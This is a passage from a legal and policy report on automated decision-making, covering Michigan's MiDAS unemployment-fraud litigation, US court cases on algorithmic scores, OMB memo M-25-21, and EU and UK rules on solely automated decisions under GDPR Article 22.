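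According to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS automatically found fraud if someone earned income during a quarter but reported none for any week of that quarter. This rule would wrongly flag a worker who earned wages throughout January, lost the job on the last day of the month and truthfully reported no income in February, because the employer's records would show earnings for the quarter.

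The questionnaire gave claimants a poor chance of correcting the mistake. It did not explain why they were suspected, and some of its multiple-choice answers led directly to a fraud finding, as did failing to return it. The agency sent it to the claimant's online account, which many people had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits. The plaintiffs alleged that most of these people learned of the finding only after the time to appeal had run out.

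The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, on top of repayment, so a person who had received $1,000 could owe $5,000. In an earlier federal suit over MiDAS, the judge dismissed a claim that these "quintuple" fines were unconstitutionally excessive but let the due process claim proceed, according to Metro Times. One plaintiff in the later case faced a penalty of $29,000, according to the Eastern District of Michigan.

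Gilman, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, reports that the system accused more than 40,000 people in two years. The best-known error rate comes from a review of 22,000 fraud determinations, which found no fraud in 93% of them, or roughly 20,500 cases. The summary of the 2019 ruling attributes this review to the state's Auditor General. The review covered only about half the number of people accused, and the rate among the rest could have been higher or lower, though commentators often apply the 93% to everyone.

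A rough calculation shows how the *Mathews* test applies to a system like this. Suppose a clerk spends half an hour checking each finding, at a cost to the agency of $25, and catches only one mistake in ten. The agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, one of the people it wrongly accused. If that were a typical demand and 93% of findings were wrong, each check would prevent an average of about $1,850 in wrongful demands (0.93 × 0.1 × $19,910). That is far more than the $25 cost, so the test would strongly favor a human check.

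If only one finding in a thousand were wrong, the same check would prevent about $2 in losses and cost $25. Judges do not do this arithmetic, and they can give weight to things it leaves out, such as the value of being heard. But the case for human review weakens as a system becomes more accurate, even if the law does not change. An agency that wanted to drop its reviewers would need good evidence of the error rate, and Michigan had been running MiDAS without it.

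### Seven years from a seized refund to a right to damages

Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014 after leaving his job at a manufacturer. He appealed on time, but the agency still took his tax refund. The dates below come mostly from the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2014 | The agency tells Bauserman that he misled it and owes $19,910 |
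| 16 June 2015 | The agency intercepts his tax refund |
| August 2015 | The agency switches off automatic fraud decisions |
| 9 September 2015 | Bauserman sues on behalf of everyone in his position |
| 30 September 2015 | The agency declares its findings against him "null and void" and later returns the money |
| July 2017 | The state's Court of Appeals rules that he sued too late |
| 2019 | The Michigan Supreme Court revives the case |
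| 26 July 2022 | The same court rules, by four votes to three, that he can seek damages |
| October 2022 | The state agrees to settle for $20 million |

The dispute over whether the plaintiffs' claims were too late took two years. Michigan gives people six months to notify the state of such a claim, and the agency argued that this period began when it issued the fraud finding. Under that reading, a claimant who never saw the notice of the finding could lose the right to sue before learning of any reason to. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the period began when the agency took the property. That made the claims of Bauserman and another plaintiff, Teddy Broe, timely, but a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, was still too late.

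In the 2022 ruling, Justice Megan Cavanagh held for the majority that people can recover money from the state for a breach of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature can create a right to damages. The majority had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it did not find that MiDAS had violated due process, and it set no conditions on future use of such software. The agency had stopped the automatic findings nearly seven years earlier, before any court had ruled, and had told the judge in the earlier federal suit that employees now reviewed and issued every finding.

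Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that about 40,000 workers could now sue. The $20 million settlement would come to $500 each before lawyers' fees if split evenly among that many people. The agency had already returned what it took from Bauserman and Broe, so the settlement compensated people like them for the years of trouble.

Claimants elsewhere cannot count on the same result. The Michigan court noted that state courts are close to evenly divided on whether people can sue for damages under a state constitution. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains that the US Supreme Court had just made it almost impossible to sue for damages directly under the US Constitution without permission from Congress. Someone harmed by a federal system like MiDAS would therefore be in a weaker position than Bauserman.

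### Suing the officials: the Cahoo case

Patti Cahoo and other claimants instead sued the people who ran the agency and contractors that had helped build the system. Federal law allows damages against individual state officials, but qualified immunity protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established.

In an early win for the claimants, the Sixth Circuit held in 2019 that the right to a hearing before losing benefits was clearly established, even when a computer rather than a person ended them. The ruling matters for automation because it stops officials from arguing that existing law doesn't cover new technology. But the court was judging allegations, and it warned the claimants that they would have to prove them.

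By 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* had four plaintiffs left and no class action. The evidence showed that none of the four had lost a payment while still receiving benefits. MiDAS had made its findings about periods that were already over, and the state began collecting the money months or years later, after sending notices that offered several levels of appeal. The judges said that no earlier ruling had clearly found this arrangement unconstitutional, and they gave the last two supervisors immunity without deciding whether the forms were constitutional. Another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, asked to join the suit after the trial judge refused to let it proceed as a class action, but she was too late because she had waited nearly four years.

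Under the 2023 ruling, an agency can fairly safely automate a fraud finding if it leaves current payments alone, sends a notice, and allows 30 days for a protest before the finding becomes final. A claimant who does not open the notice, and so does not protest in time, loses. This is close to level 6 on the scale of automation, where a person has limited time to veto the computer's decision, except that here the person is the claimant.

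### Home care, teacher ratings and sentencing

In three other disputes the challengers knew that an algorithm was involved, and their main difficulty was finding out how it worked.

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to allocate home care to disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously used their judgement to recommend hours. Under the new system, a nurse entered the answers to a long questionnaire, and the algorithm sorted the person into a group with a fixed allowance. Many people lost hours although their condition had not improved. Their lawyers also found coding mistakes, including one that affected people with cerebral palsy.

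The recipients won on a narrow ground. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the method because the department had not properly notified the public before adopting it. Like the federal limits on rulemaking, that requirement concerns how an agency makes a rule. The court did not require the state to restore the nurses' discretion, and the department could adopt an algorithm again if it gave proper notice.

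The Houston school district rated teachers partly with a statistical model that estimated how much each had improved students' test scores, and it used the ratings in dismissal decisions. The software company SAS treated the formula as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed. He reasoned that a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code might make a score wrong, and that teachers who could not check their scores had no real chance to contest them.

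The same judge rejected the argument that the model was too unreliable to use. The Constitution lets a government employer use a blunt tool that has some rational connection to its purpose, and test scores have some connection to teaching. He also did not order SAS to reveal its formula, because if the secrecy made fair procedure impossible, the remedy was for the district to stop using the scores for dismissals. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently verify.

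Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, and that a score based on group statistics denied him an individualized sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016), and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

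In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a score must also warn the judge about its weaknesses, including the secrecy of the formula and studies that had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. The court did not explain how an appeal judge could tell whether a score had determined the sentence, since the sentencing judge could give the same independent reasons either way. The court counted it against Loomis that he could check some of the answers used to calculate his score, although this did not show him how the formula weighted them.

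The Houston and Wisconsin rulings differ partly because the scores played different roles. The district judge in Houston had evidence that a low rating could lead to a teacher's dismissal, while the sentencing judge in Wisconsin said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If that distinction holds, an agency can protect a secret model by calling it one factor among several. Courts then have to determine how much the score mattered, which is hard to do from a written decision.

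### The executive's own rules: memorandum M-25-21

The federal government also has a rule about AI that applies before anyone sues. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the President, issued memorandum M-25-21 (Executive Office of the President, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). The memo mostly urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. It excludes national security systems, and the safeguards do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

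An AI use is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. A use can qualify even if a person oversees it. OMB presumes that many listed uses are high-impact if they meet the principal-basis test, including deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud against government programmes, setting penalties and assessing risk for sentencing or parole. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

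For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. They must provide "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suited to the use, though OMB does not require a person to review each case. People who receive a negative result must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency can extend an existing appeals process to AI-assisted decisions. If a system does not meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop using it.

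The requirements have two main exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the finding every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them.

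These rules would not have covered MiDAS because it belonged to a state. They might not cover a federal copy either, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, and MiDAS applied logic trees. The definition does include technically simple systems, but that provision probably would not extend to a set of if-then rules. MiDAS wrongly accused some 20,000 people, but a federal copy might therefore have needed less checking than a chatbot that helped staff draft letters, if a court or regulator relied on those letters.

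 A machine-learning model that did MiDAS's job more accurately would face the full list of safeguards.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or switch the systems off. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies, and had stopped deploying four others. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that had neither replied nor published an updated inventory. Very few agencies had used a waiver.

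Waivers may be rare because reclassifying a system is easier. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Some of these changes may have been right, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's benefits. But agencies classify their own systems, and they would have to do the extra work for any they classify as high-impact.

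The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general drew attention to a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). The inspector general thought the pilot met OMB's definition, but SBA managers said it did not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. Whether a flag is the principal basis for an accusation depends on what investigators do next, and Michigan's experience is a good reason to find that out before relying on flags. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

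ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) covers an inspector general's review of five systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its work. The IRS had acknowledged that the systems were high-impact, but two had no documented impact assessment and it had assessed the other three under older guidance. Managers said in July that they were still waiting for instructions from the Treasury. The IRS promised to complete the assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

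In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, advised agencies on when AI in hiring counts as high-impact. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides from it. If the official merely ratifies the output, it is a principal basis, and the safeguards for high-impact AI apply.

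This distinction is sensible, and very close to the one between meaningful human involvement and a formal sign-off. But an agency has to draw it in advance for a whole workflow, while the answer depends on how each official behaves when busy. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome without the agency classing it as high-impact. Under OPM's advice, software can summarise and assess candidates without any of the minimum safeguards if the official's review is as independent as the agency expects.

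Staff cuts make that expectation harder to meet. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He was talking about AI agents on computer networks, not decisions about benefits, and he wanted the agents to have minimal privileges and constant monitoring. But a department without enough staff to watch its networks may also have too few people to read files.

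### Whether anyone outside the executive can enforce the memorandum

Probably nobody can enforce M-25-21 directly. It relies on reports to OMB, published inventories and the agencies' own officials, contains no penalty, and gives members of the public no right to sue. The executive order behind it carries the usual disclaimer that it creates no rights enforceable in court, and judges are generally reluctant to let outsiders enforce the government's internal instructions. Inspectors general can investigate and make recommendations, but they work within the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, criticised the SBA's reporting in May 2026 but cannot order it to do anything. Unless Congress writes the safeguards into a statute, OMB can withdraw them with another memorandum, just as M-25-21 replaced one that was about a year old.

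Someone challenging a decision would have to use the memorandum indirectly. In a due process case, the memorandum would help show that human review was a practical safeguard, since the government had told its own agencies to provide it. In a challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, a lawyer could argue that the agency ignored its own standard without explanation. To make either argument, the person would have to know that AI played a part in the decision. The public inventory is the obvious place to check, but it did not list the SBA's fraud pilot.

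## Article 22 of the GDPR: the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine takes alone, if the decision seriously affects them. They do not have to show that the machine made a mistake. American due process has no such general rule. The article has applied since 25 May 2018 to both companies and public bodies, including banks, taxi apps and benefits offices. It has three exceptions, and an organisation can also avoid it by showing that a person took part in the decision. Much of the litigation has been about how much that person must do.

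### From a French statute to the GDPR

In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed a French government plan, known as Safari, to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. The scandal led to a data protection law in January 1978. Its second article barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Officials and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The rule for judges was much stricter, but the rule for officials and companies is the one that spread to the rest of Europe.

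The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required every member state to grant a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. In 1992, explaining an earlier draft, the European Commission had worried that computer output looks objective, and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. But the right covered only decisions based solely on the computer's output, so on its face it did not address this risk of automation bias in human decision-makers.

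The GDPR replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive, whose rule on automated decisions covered only those based on an evaluation of the person. Article 22 dropped that limit, added explicit consent as an exception and narrowed the exception for contracts. The Directive had allowed an automated decision in the course of a contract if it granted the person's request. Under the GDPR, the decision must be "necessary" for the contract even if it grants the request.

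### What each part of the article covers

Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

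The word "solely" gives organisations the most room to avoid Article 22. A system that acts and at most informs somebody afterwards, as at levels 7 to 10 of the automation scale, clearly meets the condition. A system that recommends an outcome to a clerk does not obviously meet it, so an organisation may be able to avoid the article at little cost by adding a clerk.

The main guidance on the third condition is the 2018 guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since replaced. Under these guidelines, cancelling a contract, denying a social benefit and refusing entry to a country all have legal effects, and decisions about credit, jobs, health care or education can be similarly significant. Most targeted advertising is not similarly significant, but the regulators thought it could be if, for example, a company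 kept showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone it knew was in financial trouble.

An organisation may still automate a decision that meets all three conditions if one of the exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

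Public agencies can seldom use the contract or consent exceptions. A benefit claimant has no contract with the state, and consent is hardly free when refusing it might cost someone their income. An agency that wants to deny benefits automatically therefore usually needs a statute, and national legislatures have differed on whether to provide one.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, the statute itself must contain safeguards. Decisions under any of the exceptions may use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law that serves a substantial public interest, and safeguards are required in either case.

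### A prohibition or a right to object?

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 restricts automated decisions when nobody complains. If it gives people a right that they have to claim, a lender may automate its refusals until an applicant objects. If it is a prohibition, the lender must qualify for one of the exceptions before automating them. The difference is large in practice because few applicants know the article exists, and even fewer know that software refused them.

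The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right that individuals must invoke, rather than a prohibition that applies even if they do nothing. It grants a "right" and sits in the chapter on individuals' rights, next to the right to object to data processing. Luca Tosoni, a legal scholar, defended this reading in a 2021 paper. Regulators had treated Article 22 as a prohibition in their 2018 guidelines, and the structure of the article supports them. The exception for explicit consent would have little purpose if a decision were lawful whenever the person failed to object. The neighbouring right to object also shows that the drafters knew how to write a right that depends on an objection.

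In December 2023, in a case about a credit score, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle, and that it can be infringed even if the person affected does not invoke it.

### SCHUFA and the formal human decision-maker

Case C-634/21 concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, so she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court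 of Justice of the EU.

SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because it had only supplied a score and the bank had refused the loan. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted much the same argument in 2014, under the earlier law, holding that scoring was not an automated decision if a person still had to make the final one.

The argument left applicants with no useful remedy. The bank could say that its clerk had made the decision, so Article 22 did not apply. The agency knew how the score worked, but it could say that it had made no decision and so owed no explanation. The Court of Justice saw that this reading would make Article 22 easy to circumvent. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led to a refusal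 in almost all cases.

Suppose two banks receive scores from the same agency, and each has 1,000 applicants with low scores and 1,000 with high ones. Staff at the first bank refuse 980 of the low scorers and 50 of the high scorers. Staff at the second refuse 600 low scorers and 450 high scorers, because they also study payslips and bank statements. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score, so the agency has taken an automated decision about each of that bank's applicants and needs one of the exceptions. The second bank probably doesn't draw strongly on the score.

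Oddly, the agency's legal position depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not be able to observe. After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers had told it the score was important but usually not decisive on its own. Those customers had an obvious interest in giving that answer. The judges also set no threshold for "strongly", so a bank that refuses 80% of low scorers and 30% of high scorers would have to guess whether it meets that test.

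The ruling still removes much of the benefit of adding a nominal human to avoid Article 22. The European judges looked past the person making the final decision and examined the calculation because that person accepted its result almost automatically. The US Supreme Court took the opposite approach in the FCC case, treating the rate at which an agency approves an outsider's figures as legally irrelevant.

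Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA reasoning within a single public body. The Austrian employment service had built an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, while its advisers formally decided what help each person would receive. The court sent the case back for findings on how far the advisers' decisions depended on the algorithm's result. This extension is useful because a public office that scores its own claimants cannot shift responsibility to a separate agency or bank.

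It is less clear whether the reasoning covers a language model that writes a draft ruling, because the Court of Justice's answer was about probability values and a person's ability to pay. But if a European benefits office used a tool like Nevada's and its staff signed almost every draft unchanged, a claimant's lawyer would have a good argument that the software had decided the case.

### How much the person must do

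Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply automated results without any real influence over them. A human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Several drivers, helped by a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, took Uber to court for closing their accounts after its systems flagged signs of fraud. Uber said that employees in its risk team had examined the cases and made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not proved it. Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts. The judges concluded that the human involvement had been little more than a symbolic act.

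The burden of proof decided the outcome. Drivers cannot know what happened in an office in another country, so a rule requiring them to prove that no review took place would almost never help them. Uber had to supply the evidence instead, and its general description of a review process was not enough.

In related rulings on the same day, the court considered how Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, allocated rides, set pay and scored drivers for fraud. It treated several of these systems as producing similarly significant effects because they affect a driver's income day after day. This approach is sensible for gig work, where companies could otherwise argue that each automated decision, such as giving one ride to another driver, is too trivial to challenge. The court was not persuaded by the companies' objection that explaining the systems would reveal trade secrets. In October 2023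 a district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the order to explain its decisions about two of the drivers.

An organisation defending its reviewers would probably like to cite a figure such as the share of automated results they overturn, but that share is hard to interpret. If reviewers overturn 1% of fraud flags and 1% of the flags are wrong, they may be catching every mistake. If 3% are wrong, they are missing at least two-thirds of the mistakes. An overturn rate near zero is suspicious when the system is known to make mistakes, but it takes an independent check of a sample of files to show whether the review is real. Records of the time spent on each file, the documents the reviewer opened and the reasons for agreeing also help.

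### Explaining a score

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, would not explain the assessment adequately, even after an Austrian court had found it in breach.

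The judges held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. They suggested it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

Such an explanation is easy to produce for a simple score. Suppose that an applicant starts with 450 points and needs 600 to be accepted. The applicant gains one point for every €10 of monthly income, and loses 40 for each late payment and 30 for having moved house in the past year. If the company's records show an income of €2,000, one late payment and a recent move, the applicant scores 580 and the company refuses. It could tell the applicant that €200 more in monthly income, no late payment, or no recent move would have reversed the refusal. An applicant who had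 lived at the same address for ten years would then see that the company's records were wrong.

This method is weaker when the file contains several errors. Suppose the file also contained a second late payment, which would lower the score to 540, and that both this payment and the house move were mistakes. Correcting only one of them gives 580 or 570, which is still a refusal, while correcting both gives 610. A company that described only single changes could leave out the combination that would have reversed the refusal. More complicated models have many such combinations, and a company has some freedom to choose which to mention.

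The judges ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right of access. National law may not decide the matter in the company's favour in advance. This rule would have helped the Houston teachers, because the American judge did not order the vendor to reveal its formula to anyone. But the right to an explanation is only certain for decisions that fall under Article 22, so an organisation that can show meaningful human involvement may also avoid the duty to explain.

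### Fines

Data protection authorities can also act without a lawsuit. In 2021 Italy's regulator fined Foodinho, the food delivery company that operates as Glovo, €2.6 million, partly because riders could not get a person to review automated results that affected their work. In 2025 Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to tell customers who asked why it had automatically refused them credit cards.

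Those amounts are small beside the €825 million fine on Uber that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, linked to Article 22 in October 2026. It would be more than 300 times the Foodinho penalty. The GDPR caps fines for breaching people's rights at 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, so only a company with a turnover of at least €20.6 billion could receive a fine of that size. The Uber fine's value as a precedent would depend on what the regulator found about who took the decisions, and on whether judges agreed.

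### The Commission's proposal and the Council's changes

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a two-part package that it presented as a simplification of EU digital law. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council adopted the part amending the AI Act (file 2025/0359) on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The part amending the GDPR (file 2025/0360), which would introduce a new Article 22, is still in negotiation.

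The Commission proposed replacing the "right not to be subject" with a statement that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. It also proposed relaxing the contract exception, so that a decision could count as necessary for the contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Commission's text appears in the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working document in which the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, marked up the proposal.

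European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, objected to both changes. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* argued that the Commission would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi expected automation to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The first objection is overstated, because the Commission's version would prohibit almost the same decisions as the current one. A rule that allows something only in three cases still forbids it in every other case. But the new version would drop the word "right". This could matter in court, where a person who can point to an individual right is in a stronger position than one who can only point to a company's breach of a condition. The Court of Justice also based its SCHUFA ruling on the existing wording, and companies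 would surely argue that a new text requires a new interpretation.

The change to the contract exception is the more serious one. Under the regulators' guidelines, automation is unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well, though a business with tens of thousands of job applicants may need software to sift them. An online lender that receives 50,000 applications a month would need about 104 full-time staff if each application took a person 20 minutes, so it has a reasonable case that automation is necessary. A lender with ten applications a day needs one person for a little over three hours, so it would struggle to use the exception on the current reading. Under the Commission's wording, the small lender could probably automate too, because the existence of a human alternative would no longer count against it. It is hard to say what "necessary" would still exclude, except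 perhaps decisions that the contract doesn't need at all.

Companies can reasonably object that a strict reading of the present rule makes the contract exception nearly useless, because a person could in theory take almost any decision that a computer takes. Some customers want an answer in seconds, and the article contains no exemption for people who get the loan they asked for. A cautious lender might respond by employing a clerk to press a button, which costs money and delays the customer without producing any real review. The 1995 Directive avoided part of this problem by excluding customers whose requests were granted. Restoring that rule would allow instant approvals and keep the protection for people who are refused, who need it more. The Commission's text does not distinguish between approvals and refusals.

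The Council's February 2026 draft, under the Cypriot presidency, removed the Article 22 amendment, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, brings the amendment back in a different form, which restores the "right not to be subject" and puts the exceptions in the same sentence. The table compares the versions.

| Version | Basic rule | Contract exception |
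|---|---|---|
| GDPR as in force | Right not to be subject to the decision | Decision must be necessary for the contract |
| Commission, November 2025 | Solely automated decisions allowed only in three cases | Necessary, even if a person could take the decision |
| Council presidency, February 2026 | No change to the GDPR | No change to the GDPR |
| Council presidency, May 2026 | Right not to be subject to the decision, with three exceptions | Necessary; the preamble adds that a human alternative is no obstacle |

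The May draft also corrected an error in the Commission's version, which merged the exceptions into the first paragraph but left the safeguards attached to a paragraph that would no longer exist. The presidency rewrote the whole article so that the right to human intervention still applies to decisions based on contracts or consent. It kept the Commission's statement in the preamble that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

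Supporters of the original reform were disappointed. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, welcomed the clarification about contracts but regretted that the presidency had moved it from the binding text to the preamble, which judges may use to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. He also thought the presidency had restored the approach of the SCHUFA ruling, and he criticised the role it gave the EDPB in setting criteria for Article 22. That role is not entirely new, since issuing guidelines on the exceptions is already one of the EDPB's tasks under the GDPR.

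The May draft indicates what governments wanted at that point and may not match their final position. Another disputed clause, on using personal data to develop AI, shows how quickly the drafts changed. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* recounts that the Cypriot presidency kept that clause in February and moved it to the preamble in May, and the Irish presidency returned it to the binding text on 3 September.

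The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary from 10 November, describes changes to the rules on pseudonymised data, cookies and the reporting of data breaches. Talks with the European Parliament would begin once its members had agreed their own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported. According to the privacy group noyb, as relayed in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most centre-right members favoured looser digital rules, centre-left members defended the existing law and far-right groups increasingly opposed the proposals. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 22 applies as the EU enacted it in 2016 and as the Court of Justice interpreted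 it in SCHUFA.

### The United Kingdom's replacement

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposed. From 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation can now make a significant decision by software alone without fitting it into one of three exceptions, if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

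The old restriction still applies, in a narrower form, to sensitive data. If a decision uses information about someone's health, for instance, the organisation generally needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. A benefits office that assesses disability would face tighter limits than one that checks earnings. Organisations also may not take solely automated significant decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new category that includes preventing crime and responding to emergencies.

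For ordinary data, the UK has in effect adopted the reading of Article 22 that the Court of Justice rejected. An organisation can lawfully make an automated decision, and the person affected must then ask for a human to step in. Defenders of the change can say that this lets reviewers spend their time on people who want a review, since many applicants will be content with the answer. But the people who most need a review may be the least likely to ask for one. Michigan's unemployment claimants had a right to appeal, and many missed the deadline because they never saw the notice.

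Unlike EU law, the Act defines a solely automated decision, as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and an organisation must consider how far profiling produced the result. This should cover decisions where a clerk signs whatever the software recommends. It is less certain whether the definition also covers a credit agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores, because EU judgments from after 2020 do not bind UK courts, although judges may take them into account.

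Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can make regulations that specify when human involvement is or is not meaningful. Parliament must approve the regulations but cannot amend them. A minister could use this power to declare that two-minute reviews are not meaningful, or, under pressure to clear a backlog, that they are. If they were declared meaningful, decisions that relied on them would fall outside the rules on automated decisions, including the duty to offer a human review.

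## Laws that reserve a decision for a person: Germany, France, California and Albania

A reserved decision is one that the law requires a person to make, even if a machine could make it under close supervision. A duty to supervise lets the machine produce the result but requires that people be able to monitor it, correct it or switch it off. If a law forbids software to refuse a hardship waiver, an agency cannot defend an automated refusal by proving that its software is accurate and that trained staff monitor it every day. That would be a good defence under a duty to supervise.

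A law that reserves a decision for a person still applies after a gradual handover to software, because compliance depends on current practice. But somebody has to determine when a machine has taken the decision, and an official who confirms a recommendation may be enough to satisfy the law. France's 1978 rule for judges was strict on this point, since it applied even though a judge signs every judgment. The newer rules in Germany, France, California and Albania all allow software to advise.

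### Germany: section 35a and the test of discretion

In German law, an administrative act is an authority's binding decision in an individual case, such as a fee notice or the refusal of a permit. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect on 1 January 2017, allows an authority to issue one entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, Lexmea online edition). Most of the federal states have copied the section, according to Guckelberger's *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024).

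An authority has discretion when the statute leaves it a choice about what to do, usually with the word "may". It has a margin of assessment when it has the last word on whether the facts meet a condition. Examiners marking a paper have such a margin, and courts correct their marks only for certain kinds of error.

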